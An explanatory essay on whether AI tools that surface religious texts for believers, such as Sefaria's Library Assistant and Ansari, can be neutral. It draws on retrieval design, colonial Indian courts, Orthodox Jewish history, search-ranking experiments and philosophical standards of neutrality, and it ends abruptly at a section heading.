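# Is an AI tool neutral when it only surfaces a religious tradition's texts for its believers?

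## How an AI tool finds religious texts for a believer

A surfacing tool is an AI system that finds and shows a religious tradition's texts in answer to a question, with a disclaimer that it gives no ruling of its own. Its most interested users are adherents, who belong to the tradition and treat its texts as bearing on what to do. An adherent who reads a passage about fasting may fast because of it, whereas a historian can read it as evidence of what people once believed. So it matters which passages the tool shows, and whether it can steer people towards a ruling without giving one.

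Software that brings scripture to lay readers is older than chatbots. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces its history from Qur'an databases on CD-ROM and websites of fatwas (scholars' legal opinions) in the 1990s, through sermons on YouTube and TikTok, to the chatbots of this decade. Over that time, many Muslims began looking up religious answers online, a practice nicknamed "Sheikh Google", and the boundary between a scholar's view and a layman's reading blurred. Convenience is part of the appeal. In Hyphen's *AI has ‘revolutionised’ Islamic learning. Is it coming for scholars next?* (2025), Tawheed Khan, a hospital administrator in Leeds, says he would rather ask ChatGPT than "pester a shaikh or an imam".

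eJewishPhilanthropy's *As AI spreads, Jewish groups grapple with what it means* uses a practical question about Jewish dietary law as its example. The law keeps meat and milk apart, and observant households keep separate utensils for each. Someone has dipped a dairy spoon into a meat saucepan that holds only hot vegetables, and the question is what, if anything, they now have to do with the spoon.

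Suppose a believer types a question into the Library Assistant, a chatbot from Sefaria, a nonprofit that has run a free digital library of Jewish texts since 2011. eJewishPhilanthropy reports that the library holds 383 million words, while The Jewish Chronicle reports nearly 390 million. Sefaria released an early version of the chatbot in March 2026 and announced the Library Assistant itself on 10 August (Sefaria, 2026). It runs on Claude, a large language model made by the company Anthropic. A large language model is a program that learned to produce text from a vast amount of existing text.

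### Sorting the question

Before any search runs, a classifier called a router estimates what the user wants and sends the question to a matching set of instructions and tools. Sefaria's router has three modes: Deep Engagement for close textual study, Discovery for general learning and navigation, and Translation. Consumer Reports' *A Responsible Approach to Generative AI Development* describes one common way to build a router, which is to compare the question with predefined types and pick the closest in meaning.

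None of Sefaria's three modes is for practical rulings. The spoon question would presumably fall under Discovery or Deep Engagement, and either way the system treats it as a request for sources. This changes the question slightly, because the person asked what to do and the tool will search the library for texts about spoons and pots.

### Searching the corpus

The tool uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A language model on its own answers from patterns it learned in training, and it can produce a verse that does not exist or attribute a real opinion to the wrong rabbi. In RAG, the program first searches a corpus, which is the set of texts available to that tool, and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages. Engineers decide how to divide the books into passages, which can be as short as a verse or a single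 clause of a law code, or as long as a paragraph.

In current systems, the model turns the user's question into search queries. Sefaria's public code page, *LC Chatbot*, describes the chatbot as Claude with access to Sefaria's tools. For the spoon question, the model might write one query about dairy utensils in meat pots and another about food that absorbs taste from a hot vessel. The user never mentioned absorbed taste, but halakhah (Jewish law) uses that concept, so a query that includes it is more likely to find the right chapter.

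Keyword search finds exact words. It is good for a known phrase and poor for a question in everyday English, since a translation that reads "pot" will not match "saucepan". Semantic search gets round this with embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model assigns to a stretch of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program computes one for every passage in advance and one for the query when it arrives, and then scores how close they are. A common score is cosine similarity:

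similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q and p are the lists for the query and the passage. The top half multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom half divides that sum by the product of their lengths. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1.

The Institute for the Study of the Ancient World (ISAW) at New York University gives an example of such scores. It compared the sentence "I like pizza" with two verses from the *Odyssey*. The two verses scored 86% with each other, while the pizza sentence scored 74% with one verse and 71% with the other. A score means little by itself, but scores can be used to rank passages by similarity, and here the two verses are the closest pair.

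A further limit matters more for religious law. Similarity of this kind largely reflects what a text is about. A passage that permits using the spoon and one that forbids it both discuss spoons, heat and meat pots, so they may score almost the same. Small differences in wording can then determine which ranks higher.

The program ranks the passages by score and keeps the highest-scoring few, called the top-k, where k is a number the engineers choose. If k is 5, the model never receives the sixth passage, even if it scored almost as high as the fifth, and the person asking has no sign that it exists.

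Besides scoring texts, Sefaria's assistant can find them by following links. The library contains millions of links between passages that cite or discuss one another, so the model can go from a line in a law code to the commentaries on that line. It can also use "topic webs", which are groups of sources on one theme. Both methods rely partly on selections made before the user asks a question. Sefaria uses language models to detect many of the citations behind the links. On about 1,000 of its more than 5,000 topic pages, AI helped prepare the sources, headings and introductions, and staff then reviewed them.

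Readers could follow the links without a chatbot, through a sidebar beside each text. Four days after the launch, one user complained in etz hi's *the torah was given to humans not ai* (2026) that the assistant's panel opened on top of that sidebar. The layout may change, but a reader who leaves the panel where it opens will see the passages the assistant picked before those in the library's own links.

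### Writing the answer

The model now has the question, a handful of passages and its instructions. The Library Assistant's instructions forbid it to interpret the texts independently or to give a psak, a ruling on Jewish law. According to the announcement, the tool is not meant to supply easy answers, simulate rabbinic authority or replace spiritual guidance. In its principles for AI, Sefaria also commits to "multivocality without editorializing", which means showing several views where the texts disagree and declaring none of them right. The person with the spoon should therefore get citations with links and some explanation of how the authorities reason, but no instruction about what to do with the spoon.

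Sefaria's *Getting Evals Right for a Jewish AI Chatbot* describes three kinds of check on its assistant's answers. A script confirms that every link leads to a real page in the library. A second language model grades answers against the rules. When a test question asks for a ruling, an answer passes if it supplies relevant sources and leaves the decision to the user, and fails if it gives a ruling. Human experts review samples to judge whether the sources are good and whether the answer addresses the question. Staff also test requests to speak as, for example, a Reform or Haredi rabbi, because Sefaria belongs to no denomination and does not let its assistant take the voice of one. When something goes wrong, staff can edit the guiding prompts immediately without new code, so the rules that shape answers may change within a day.

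The automatic link check is useful, but it only shows that the cited page exists. Sefaria relies on its graders and on readers who click the links to check whether the page supports the sentence that cites it. The reporter who tried the tool for The Jewish Chronicle's *The AI librarian that can help with our Jewish learning* asked which of the minor prophets never feature in a haftarah, the reading from the Prophets that follows the Torah reading in synagogue. The first reply was wrong. The assistant corrected it when he pointed out the error, which helps readers who already know enough to object.

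The makers of an AI tool can choose not to have it give religious rulings, but the texts do not force that choice. Yochai, a study assistant that Rabbi Zohar Atkins launched, draws on more than 1,000 bilingual texts, most of them from Sefaria. It answers questions of Jewish law, such as whether congregants need to wear socks to synagogue, according to eJewishPhilanthropy's *With new venture Yochai, Rabbi Zohar Atkins hopes AI can make studying*. Sefaria's chief product officer, Michael Kellman, had earlier seen a bot that applied the writings of Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher and jurist, to modern questions like stem cells. He told eJewishPhilanthropy that, in response, his team was "running in the other direction".

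### Ansari's search loop

Ansari, an Islamic assistant, answers questions more directly than Sefaria does, and will set out an answer in its own words. The Ansari Project says it aims to help Muslims "practice more effectively" and to help non-Muslims understand Islam, which is a more practical aim than Sefaria's. But Ansari refers users to qualified scholars and does not try to settle legitimate disagreements between them. Between June 2023 and March 2026, it handled over 140,000 conversations in more than 25 languages, on the web, on phones and through WhatsApp.

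Its design is an agent loop. In the simplest form of RAG the program searches once and the model answers. In an agent loop the model chooses a search tool, writes a query, reads what comes back, and either searches again or starts to write. Ansari has four such tools, one for each kind of source:

- the Qur'an
- hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said, did or tacitly approved
- a multi-volume encyclopedia of fiqh, Islamic jurisprudence
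- tafsir, commentary on the Qur'an

If someone asks whether a traveller may skip a day of the Ramadan fast, the model might search the Qur'an for the verse on travellers, then the hadith for what the Prophet did on journeys, then the encyclopedia for how the schools of law treat the matter. It could also stop after the verse, because a search loop doesn't inherently require the model to continue until it has found every position.

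The developers' central principle is that Ansari should answer only from what it has retrieved from its corpus, with citations that the user can check. They have some evidence that this limits fabrication. During one Ramadan, human raters scored its answers to 34 questions at 4.41 out of 5 on average and found no fabrications. The developers describe that as a sample to extend. If one answer in twelve contained a fabrication, a sample of 34 would still contain none about one time in twenty.

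About 65% of Ansari's answers cite primary sources, compared with 82% that used references in the Ramadan test. Some of the other answers need no scripture, such as replies to a greeting or a request to rephrase something. Others may rely on the encyclopedia, which is strictly scholars' writing about the sources rather than a primary source. But if an answer on a religious matter has no citation, the user has nothing to check and must trust that the model followed the principle it was instructed to follow. Even when an answer has citations, the user can check only the passages that the search found.

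Repeating the question is not a reliable test either. *How it works*, umma.ru's guide to another Islamic assistant, says the program selects its materials and wording afresh each time, so the same question can bring different answers. It adds that answers drawn from the same sources will have the same substance. That seems optimistic, since a model can emphasize different parts of the same passage each time.

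### What people ask

Ansari's developers found that in real conversations, users often wanted practical help and sometimes sought guidance or comfort as well as facts. Of the 1,914 items of user feedback they reviewed, 85.5% were positive. The most common complaints were that the assistant got stuck in a loop, gave an incorrect answer, or did not answer the question. It also sometimes gave the previous year's dates for Ramadan, an error that a corpus of classical texts does little to prevent because it doesn't provide the current date.

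Sefaria had to guess what people would ask before it had many users. Its developers collected halakhic and other sensitive questions from online forums, including Nishmat, a Jerusalem centre of Torah study for women, and Mi Yodeya, a question-and-answer site about Judaism. They added general queries from 400 people who had tried an earlier version. So they expected requests for rulings, even though they had built the tool to refuse them.

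Sefaria suggests gentler questions to newcomers. One of its help pages offers "What does Judaism say about ______?", with science and raising kids as examples. Sefaria's *Quick Guide* has "What do Jewish texts say about gratitude?" The second wording suits a surfacing tool better because a search can show what some texts contain, while "what Judaism says" asks for the position of a whole religion, which may not have a single one.

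Sara Wolkenfeld, Sefaria's chief learning officer, told The Jewish Chronicle that the questions coming in show "little to no background knowledge". Sefaria most wants to reach the people who ask such questions, because they do not know which book to open. They are also the least able to notice when a well-known opposing opinion is missing from the list.

### Choices made before the text appears

By the time the person with the spoon reads a line of Jewish law, or the traveller a hadith, other people and their software have already chosen:

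- Which texts the tool can search. If nobody has digitised a rabbi's written reply about spoons, or the collection's editors left it out, no query will find it.
- Which grades the texts carry. Muslim scholars grade hadith for reliability and often disagree, so a builder who shows grades has to pick whose, and has to decide what happens to the reports that those scholars call weak.
- Which order the passages come in, and how many of them there are.
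- Which explanations go with them: the translation, the commentary, and the sentences in which the model tells the reader how one passage bears on the next.

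## What selecting texts has done to believers' conclusions

These choices matter to a tool's neutrality only if they change what believers decide. Nobody seems to have studied this by following the users of a religious AI tool, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. In colonial India and modern Orthodox Judaism, believers lived for decades with a change in the texts that reached them. Experiments on search engines and chatbots have comparison groups, which these historical cases lack, so they can show cause and effect, but their participants read about topics such as elections, raw milk and health care.

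### Scripture in the East India Company's courts

In 1772 the East India Company, a British trading company that had come to rule Bengal, reorganised the courts there. Its governor, Warren Hastings, wanted them to follow the Qur'an for Muslims and the "Shaster" (the shastras, Sanskrit treatises on law and duty) for Hindus in disputes about marriage, inheritance, caste and religious practice. Few British judges could read Sanskrit or Arabic, so the courts employed pandits (Brahmin scholars) and Muslim jurists to find the rule and cite a text for it.

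Relying on written texts excluded many customary rules from the start. The anthropologist Bernard Cohn, writing about land and taxes, quotes a historian's description of an India in which memory and local custom had as much authority as any written code. A court that asks for a text has trouble applying a rule that rests on memory or custom. Sorting people by religion may also have been new. There is evidence that under the Mughals, the courts of the qazis (Islamic judges) let people of any religion bring a civil dispute but did not require them to.

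The best-known inquiries concerned sati, the burning of a Hindu widow on her husband's funeral pyre. In 1805 the Company's chief criminal court in Bengal asked its pandit whether the shastras commanded a widow to burn herself with her husband's body or prohibited it, and on what conditions. He replied that women of all four castes could do so, unless they were pregnant, menstruating, below the age of puberty or had infants to look after. Because the court had asked about scripture, his answer did not address whether families in a particular district had ever followed the practice. In 1813 the government turned the pandit's conditions into instructions for magistrates and police, who were to permit the burnings that met them and stop the rest.

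In *Contentious Traditions*, a study of the debate over widow burning, Lata Mani argues that the women who burned were marginal to the debate and that the real dispute was over what counted as Hindu tradition. In her account, officials pressed the pandits for a scriptural source, gave more weight to the older text when two disagreed, and discounted customs and later commentary that ancient texts did not support. They also treated a pandit's opinion, which was one scholar's reading, as a statement of what Hinduism required of everyone. A reviewer for Times Higher Education found it striking that the widow herself never speaks in the debate as Mani describes it.

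It is harder to say whether any of this changed what Hindus did. The Company counted 378 widow burnings in the Bengal Presidency in 1815 and 839 in 1818, and critics at the time blamed the official permission. But cholera spread through Bengal from 1817 and widowed many more women, and the police may have become better at reporting, so the totals alone don't show whether the permission contributed to the rise.

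The effect on how people argued is clearer. The Bengali reformer Rammohun Roy opposed sati by citing the laws of Manu, which prescribe an austere life for widows, and he ranked Manu above the later texts that praise burning. His orthodox opponents cited texts of their own. When the government banned sati in 1829, its regulation stated that Hinduism nowhere made the practice a duty and preferred a life of retirement for the widow. So the same respect for ancient scripture supported regulated burning in 1813 and a ban sixteen years later. The preference for old texts determined which arguments counted, but the conclusion still depended heavily on which old text people cited and whether they asked if a widow was allowed to burn or required to.

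### One Hanafi manual in English

The Company could also depend less on Indian jurists by translating their books. In 1791 Charles Hamilton, a lieutenant in the Bengal Army, published an English version of the Hedaya. The governor-general and his council ordered the work, according to the British Library's catalogue entry for Hamilton's manuscript, *Translation of the Hedaya or Guide, a Compendium of the Mahommedan Laws*.

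The Hedaya (al-Hidaya in Arabic) is a twelfth-century manual of the Hanafi school, one of the four Sunni schools of law and the largest in India. It records where the school's founder, Abu Hanifa, disagreed with his own leading students, and Muslim jurists read it alongside many later commentaries and collections of fatwas. A judge with only Hamilton's volumes had just one of these works. The Hedaya did not cover inheritance, one of the subjects the courts most needed, so the judge and scholar William Jones translated a separate treatise on it the following year.

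*The foundations of modern legal structures in India* says such scholars translated "what were identified as key texts". Once a book was available in English, few people in the courtroom could challenge its place among them, because the judge could not read the competing texts. By the later nineteenth century, a European judge typically worked from the Hedaya, the treatises of Neil Baillie, earlier judgments and an 1825 handbook by William Macnaghten, which courts treated as all but decisive. In 1864 the government abolished the posts of the courts' pandits and Muslim jurists, so a judge who misread the book no longer had an official expert to correct him.

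In a case from 1897, a widow claimed a year's maintenance from her husband's estate. A verse of the Qur'an mentions providing for widows for a year, but the Hedaya gives her no maintenance. The Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal, followed the manual, holding that it would be wrong for judges to set their own reading of the Qur'an against such old and respected commentators. Officials had done the reverse with sati, ranking the older scripture above the commentary. Still, the ruling didn't distort Islamic law. Most Muslim jurists had also concluded that widows were not owed the year's maintenance, because a later verse giving them a share of the inheritance replaced the verse on maintenance.

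Anderson (1996), in *Islamic Law and the Colonial Encounter in British India*, argues that, overall, the colonial courts' preference for textual sources inclined them towards highly orthodox forms of Islamic law, which they applied more widely and rigorously than anyone had before colonial rule. If he is right, the courts' reliance on texts subjected people who had lived by local custom to a stricter law they had not chosen.

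Historians have since objected to accounts in which the British chose and Indians obeyed. Islamic Law Blog's *The Birth of Anglo-Muhammadan Law in India* (2020) introduces a project that rejects the choice between "continuity" and "rupture" and follows the reasoning of Muslim lawyers and judges, who differed in their training in Islamic law and their commitment to it. Chatterjee (2014) similarly treats the Indian judges and administrators of the late eighteenth century as thinkers with intellectual resources of their own. The dissertation *Between Community and Qānūn* raises a different objection, that scholars have concentrated on codes and translations, and studies the local work of qazis and muftis (jurists who write fatwas) instead.

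The dispute over family endowments supports these historians. Muslims could dedicate property to God and direct the income to their own descendants, and then to the poor if the line died out. In 1894 the Privy Council refused to recognise such an endowment. Syed Ameer Ali, a Muslim judge in Calcutta, had defended these endowments by citing hadith and Hanafi books, and Muslims campaigned until legislation restored them in 1913. Many Muslims evidently still believed that Islam allowed them during the two decades when the courts restricted their use.

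The Indian cases are strong evidence that officials' selection of texts changed court decisions and the terms in which people argued. They are much less informative about private belief. A court can also enforce its reading of a text, which a tool that only surfaces texts cannot do.

### Practice learned from books

Nobody forced texts on Orthodox Jews in the twentieth century, so their case is closer to that of someone using an app. In *Rupture and Reconstruction* (1994), the historian Haym Soloveitchik described the change in religious Jewry over the previous generation as the "new and controlling role" of texts in religious life.

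Before that, he argued, Jewish practice was largely mimetic, meaning people learned it by imitation. Muskat's *Professor Soloveitchik’s “Rupture and Reconstruction” 25 Years Later* explains that people follow a position because their parents and grandparents followed it. Eleff's *On the Reception of “Rupture and Reconstruction”* says that children in Eastern Europe absorbed their religion from family and neighbourhood. From the late nineteenth century, Orthodox Jews depended increasingly on texts to learn how to live as Jews. This dependence grew after the Holocaust, when the community could no longer rely on imitation and memory.

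One of Soloveitchik's examples concerns matzah, the unleavened bread of Passover. Jewish law requires each person to eat at least an olive's bulk of it at the Passover meal. For centuries people ate roughly as much as they had seen their parents eat. In the eighteenth century some eminent rabbis calculated that the old measures must have been much larger than people assumed, but most households carried on as before. Many observant Jews adopted the larger amounts in the twentieth century, generations after the argument for them was published. The change came when people began to judge family custom by written sources, where before they might have dismissed a source that contradicted the custom.

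A tool that surfaces texts can supply only what someone wrote down. Its corpus won't include a grandmother's practice with a dairy spoon if nobody recorded it, and a believer who reads the written sources may conclude that the grandmother was doing it wrong.

The essay is limited evidence, though, that the spread of texts made practice stricter. It is one historian's interpretation of his own community. The spread of texts also coincided with mass migration, the murder of much of European Jewry and, later, long years of study for many more young men, any of which could have had the same effect. In *Responding to "Rupture and Reconstruction"*, Hillel Goldberg (2019) thanked Soloveitchik for raising critical issues but questioned the accuracy of his conclusions, his evidence and especially his methods. Even admirers may have taken Soloveitchik to claim more than he did. The Jewish Press (2022)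 reports that he insisted from the start that parts of the essay's reception were serious misunderstandings.

Another reply is that Jews had turned from custom to texts before. Aspaqlaria's *Rupture and Reconstruction at 25 Years* (2019) suggests that persecution and relocation drove the compilation of the Mishnah and the Talmuds, the founding texts of rabbinic law. It adds that a refugee from the Spanish expulsion produced the Shulchan Aruch, the sixteenth-century code that is still central to Jewish practice. On this view, Jews turn to texts when upheaval stops them from learning custom by imitation, so their reliance on texts is partly a result of the upheaval. That weakens the idea that books displaced custom by themselves. It leaves open whether people who have lost the custom decide differently depending on which books they have.

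### What a searchable database did to rulings

The Responsa Project, a database from Bar-Ilan University in Israel, is the nearest thing to a natural test of how selecting texts affects believers' conclusions. Responsa are rabbis' written replies to questions of Jewish law. The Associated Press' *‘Computer Rabbi’ Answers Jewish Legal Questions* (1985) described rabbis checking obscure points with a computer instead of another rabbi. The computer then held 50,000 questions and answers, from 250 of some 3,000 volumes. By the time of The Forward's *A Wikipedia for Jews*, a DVD edition held more than 92,000, and everyone had access to material once limited to scholars who knew "in which dusty volume" to look. Bar-Ilan University's *"Responsa" Project* page now lists judges, lawyers, scholars and laymen among the project's users.

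This seems likely to change rulings. Obscure opinions, whether lenient or strict, are far easier to find by searching than from memory. In 1985, when the project had entered one volume in twelve, a rabbi who searched it could also have misjudged how common an opinion was. Teachers of Jewish law have noticed the issue. YUTorah's lecture *Rabbinic Authority in the Age of the Bar Ilan Responsa Project* (2014) examines how far such resources democratise psak, and its recent example is the dispute over partnership minyanim, prayer services in which women lead some parts.

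The database's influence on rulings is a reasonable guess, but no study seems to have measured it. Such a study looks feasible because responsa name their authors and cite their precedents, and many can be dated. A researcher could compare the same rabbis' citations and conclusions before and after they began using the database.

### Experiments on search rankings

Experiments on ordinary search engines give firmer evidence that the order of results can change opinions. Epstein and Robertson (2015) began this line of work with five randomised experiments on 4,556 undecided voters. According to The Outline's *Meet the man trying to catch Google Search at its worst*, voters in the United States and India used a mock search engine called Kadoodle, where the researchers ranked results that favoured one candidate higher. They then checked whether stated voting intentions had moved towards that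 candidate.

Epstein and Robertson (2016), in *A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, summarise the result as a shift of 20% or more among undecided voters, and as much as 80% in some demographic groups. These figures are easy to misread because the researchers' main measure is the percentage growth in the favoured candidate's support. If 50 people in 100 backed a candidate before searching and 60 did afterwards, that counts as a 20% shift, though only ten people changed. Katharina Zweig examines the study critically in *Watching the watchers* and notes how widely newspapers repeated its claims. In several of the experiments, Americans chose between candidates for prime minister of Australia, and most of them knew almost nothing about the candidates. This isolates the effect of ranking well, but the results are a poor guide to how much ranking moves voters in a real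 campaign.

The basic finding has held up in later work, mostly by the same researchers. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, ran three more experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries, and their replication produced a shift of 39.0%. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, extended the design beyond elections to a wide range of topics. They conclude that biased rankings might lead people to adopt the favoured view when they have not yet formed a strong opinion. A recent convert asking about prayer may be in that position, but a lifelong Hanafi presumably is not.

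### Experiments on AI summaries and citations

An AI answer adds its own sentences to the list of sources, and one recent trial isolated the effect of those sentences. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Some participants also saw an AI summary that gave only the benefits or only the harms. A model wrote the summaries entirely from the results on the page, so they contained no information that the control group lacked.

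People's attitudes moved towards the summary. On a six-point scale, a benefit summary raised the average by 0.375 and a harm summary lowered it by 0.398, each about a quarter of a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, a random person from the benefit group would have a more favourable attitude than a random person from the control group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The harm summaries also changed people's stated intentions and policy support, while the benefit summaries had no clear effect on either. Less familiar readers were more open to the benefit summaries, but familiarity made no such difference to the harm summaries' effect on attitudes.

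This experiment is the closest to a surfacing tool, because the selective summary swayed people even though the other side was on the same page. But Xu and colleagues made the summaries one-sided on purpose, whereas Sefaria instructs its assistant to show several views. Participants also could not click on anything, the typical session took under five minutes, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted until the next day.

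The way a tool displays its sources may also affect what readers conclude. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) had 394 Americans use a chatbot to research an essay on a contested question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. Everyone got answers from the same system, and only the display of sources varied. Participants' agreement changed more with a sidebar that lined the sources up beside the text than with no source display, while the other three layouts had no clear effect. The sidebar result only just passed the usual threshold for significance, and with so many comparisons it could be luck. Still, it is a reason not to assume that displaying sources prominently can only make readers more careful.

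Links can also raise trust in an answer they don't support. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with 4,927 American adults and found that adding reference links to an AI answer raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. The rise was small, but it was about the same when the researchers swapped in a broken or irrelevant link, and they found no sign that participants noticed. They usually swapped only one link, which is easy to miss. A religious tool might make the same kind of error by giving one wrong hadith reference among several right ones.

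### How often people open the source

People rarely open the sources they are shown on ordinary search pages, yet a common defence of a surfacing tool is that readers can look at the passage and judge for themselves. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. When a page had one of Google's AI summaries, people clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits and on an ordinary result in 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

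Searches that produce a summary may differ from those that don't, so that comparison does not prove the summary caused the difference. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a field experiment that gives better evidence. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people to install a browser extension for two weeks and randomly hid the summaries from some of them. On searches where a summary would normally appear, people who did not see it made 0.61 clicks per search on ordinary results, compared with 0.38 for those who did. In a later article for ProMarket, the researchers put the reduction at 39.8%. Hiding the summaries made no difference to how satisfied people were with their searches.

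People may check few sources even when the task demands it. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, and the highest click rate on any chatbot's references was only about 12%. In He and Liu's experiment, people averaged between 0.32 and 0.85 source clicks each, depending on the layout, and most clicked on none. The average was lowest when a preview of the source popped up under the cursor, possibly because the preview seemed like enough. The 146 people in *MetaCues* (2026), a study of search tasks that lasted about an hour, opened the most sources, averaging between two and three each.

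Someone deciding how to keep a fast may well be more diligent than someone looking up raw milk. A surfacing tool also often shows the passage itself, so its users may read scripture without clicking. But they would miss the surrounding text, such as the next verse, a dissenting note, or commentary that limits the rule to a particular case.

None of these experiments tested believers on questions from their own tradition. No such trial turned up, though a search specifically for one might find it. The effect could be larger for believers, since a sacred verse has an authority for them that a web page about sweeteners lacks. It could also be smaller, because many believers have a settled practice and a rabbi or imam to ask. But the newcomers Sefaria most wants to reach are more like the people these experiments influenced, who were undecided voters and readers unfamiliar with the topic. A direct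 test would give groups of newcomers the same disputed question with different but equally authentic passages, then ask them some weeks later what they had decided to do.

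## What it would mean to surface sources neutrally

In the experiments, readers moved towards whatever view a selective page favoured. That effect alone doesn't make a page tilted. If one school of law wrote nine-tenths of everything on a subject, a list that takes nine of every ten passages from that school could be a fair sample or could give the school an unfair advantage, depending on what the list ought to match. So anyone who builds or judges a surfacing tool first needs a standard for how much exposure each position should get. A position's exposure is the share of the shown passages that support it, with passages near the top counting for more. Tilt is a systematic difference between the exposure a tool gives each position and the exposure the standard calls for.

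Political philosophers face a similar problem with the state, which many liberals think should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, distinguishes several meanings of this neutrality. A state breaks neutrality of aim if it adopts a policy in order to make one way of life more or less successful. It breaks neutrality of effect if the policy has that result, compared with some baseline, and the state does nothing to offset it. Klosko, in *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society*, notes that the liberal philosopher John Rawls claimed neutrality of aim for his theory, but not neutrality of effect. According to Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible and attempts to secure it were futile. Most defenders of state neutrality mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside, though the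 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* cites an argument that they do so too quickly.

### Five standards

For a tool that shows religious texts, neutrality could mean any of these:

- No intention to favour a side. The builder did not choose texts or settings in order to help a position.
- One rule for every text. The program puts each passage through the same procedure, whichever school wrote it.
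- Proportional exposure. Each position's exposure matches its share of something, such as the texts or the adherents.
- Equal exposure. Every recognised position gets the same amount.
- No change in the balance of opinion. After people use the tool, each position has the same share of them as before.

A tool has neutrality of aim if its builder doesn't intend to favour a side, and neutrality of effect if it leaves the balance of opinion unchanged. Using one rule for every text is close to what Patten calls neutrality of treatment, in which the state gives each side equal help, whatever the results. He illustrates it with a philanthropist who can give two worthy projects the same sum, or give each whatever amount brings them closest to equal success, which usually means unequal sums. Proportional exposure and equal exposure depend only on what appears on the page, not on the builder's motives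 or what readers later believe.

### Three schools and ten places

Suppose a tradition has three schools, A, B and C, which answer a question differently. The corpus holds 60 passages on the question from A, 30 from B and 10 from C. Among adherents, 30% follow A, 50% B and 20% C. The tool shows ten passages, and for simplicity each counts equally regardless of its position on the page.

| Standard | School A | School B | School C |
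|---|---|---|---|
| No intention to favour a side | any number | any number | any number |
| One rule: every passage has an equal chance | 6 on average | 3 on average | 1 on average |
| One rule: oldest first, if C's texts are the oldest | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Proportional to texts | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Proportional to adherents | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Equal for each school | 3⅓ | 3⅓ | 3⅓ |
| No change in opinion, all passages equally persuasive | 3 | 5 | 2 |
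| No change in opinion, A's passages twice as persuasive | about 2 | about 6 | about 2 |

A builder's intentions do not determine which texts fill the ten places. Patten gives the example of a state that makes the majority's religion official to look more legitimate, without taking any view on whether the religion is true. The state's intention favours no religion, yet most people would call the policy a clear departure from neutrality. Similarly, a builder could fill all ten places from the biggest school because that brings the fewest complaints.

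Applying one rule to every text also determines almost nothing about which texts appear. Oldest first and newest first are both uniform rules, but they can produce opposite pages. Even a random draw, which favors no text, leaves C off the page about one time in three, and the person asking sees only one page. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) notes the same problem with language models, which can be neutral on average and still biased in a particular answer.

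A uniform rule can also be of little use to a small group. Patten imagines a town that opens a field to any team sport. Everyone has the same permission, but if only a handful of residents want cricket, they will never have enough players for a game. Similarly, C's followers may rarely see enough passages to study if the tool treats their ten like all the others.

Proportional exposure requires choosing what to count. Counting texts favours schools with prolific authors, or schools whose books somebody paid to digitise. Counting adherents gives weight to people who may never have studied the question. In the example, three of the ten places go to a different school depending on which is counted.

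Under equal exposure, three schools cannot split ten places evenly, but a builder can give the spare place to each school in turn. Deciding what counts as a position is harder. If C splits into two recognised branches, each of the four positions gets 2½ places, so C's branches together get five. If A and B permit the practice and C forbids it, a builder who counts answers instead of schools finds two positions and gives C half the page, though it has a tenth of the texts. Fisher and colleagues recommend showing all reasonable viewpoints as one way to approximate neutrality. They concede that people will dispute which ones are reasonable, and that presenting views as equals can make a weak one look stronger than it is.

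To leave the balance of opinion unchanged, the builder has to predict how readers will react. In a very simple model, a fraction m of readers adopt the view of a passage picked at random from the page, and the rest keep their own:

new share = (1 − m) × old share + m × share of the page

If m is 10% and the page shows passages in proportion to each school's texts, A rises from 30% to 33%, B falls from 50% to 48%, and C falls from 20% to 19%. After five such rounds, A narrowly overtakes B as the largest school. The shares stay the same only if the page matches them, with three passages from A, five from B and two from C.

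But some passages are more persuasive than others. If each of school A's passages wins over twice as many readers as any other school's, the builder has to show fewer of them to keep opinion where it was. This standard penalises a school for arguing well, so an adherent who wants to find the better argument has good reason to reject it. The standard is also hard to apply to newcomers, many of whom have no opinion yet for the tool to preserve.

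The existing balance is also only one possible baseline. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) discusses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which Uruguay has no dealings with either side in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia but could supply a commodity that only one of them lacks. Doing nothing is neutral if the baseline is Uruguay's normal conduct, but it hurts the side with the shortage if the baseline is what Uruguay could do. Raz held that such baselines conflict and that there is no rational ground for preferring one. The critic Wojciech Sadurski replied that the warring parties' rational expectations about outside help determine the right baseline. Iwasa answers that different parties can rationally expect different things. That seems right for schools of law too, since A's followers may expect the page to look like a library while B's may expect it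 to look like their congregation.

The standards conflict partly because of arithmetic. Dai and Xiao describe a well-known result that no algorithm predicting outcomes for different groups of people can satisfy three common measures of fairness at once, unless it predicts perfectly or the outcome is equally common in every group. Similarly, the ten places on a single page can be proportional to texts, proportional to adherents and equal between the three schools only if each school has a third of the texts and a third of the adherents.

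### The case for surfacing

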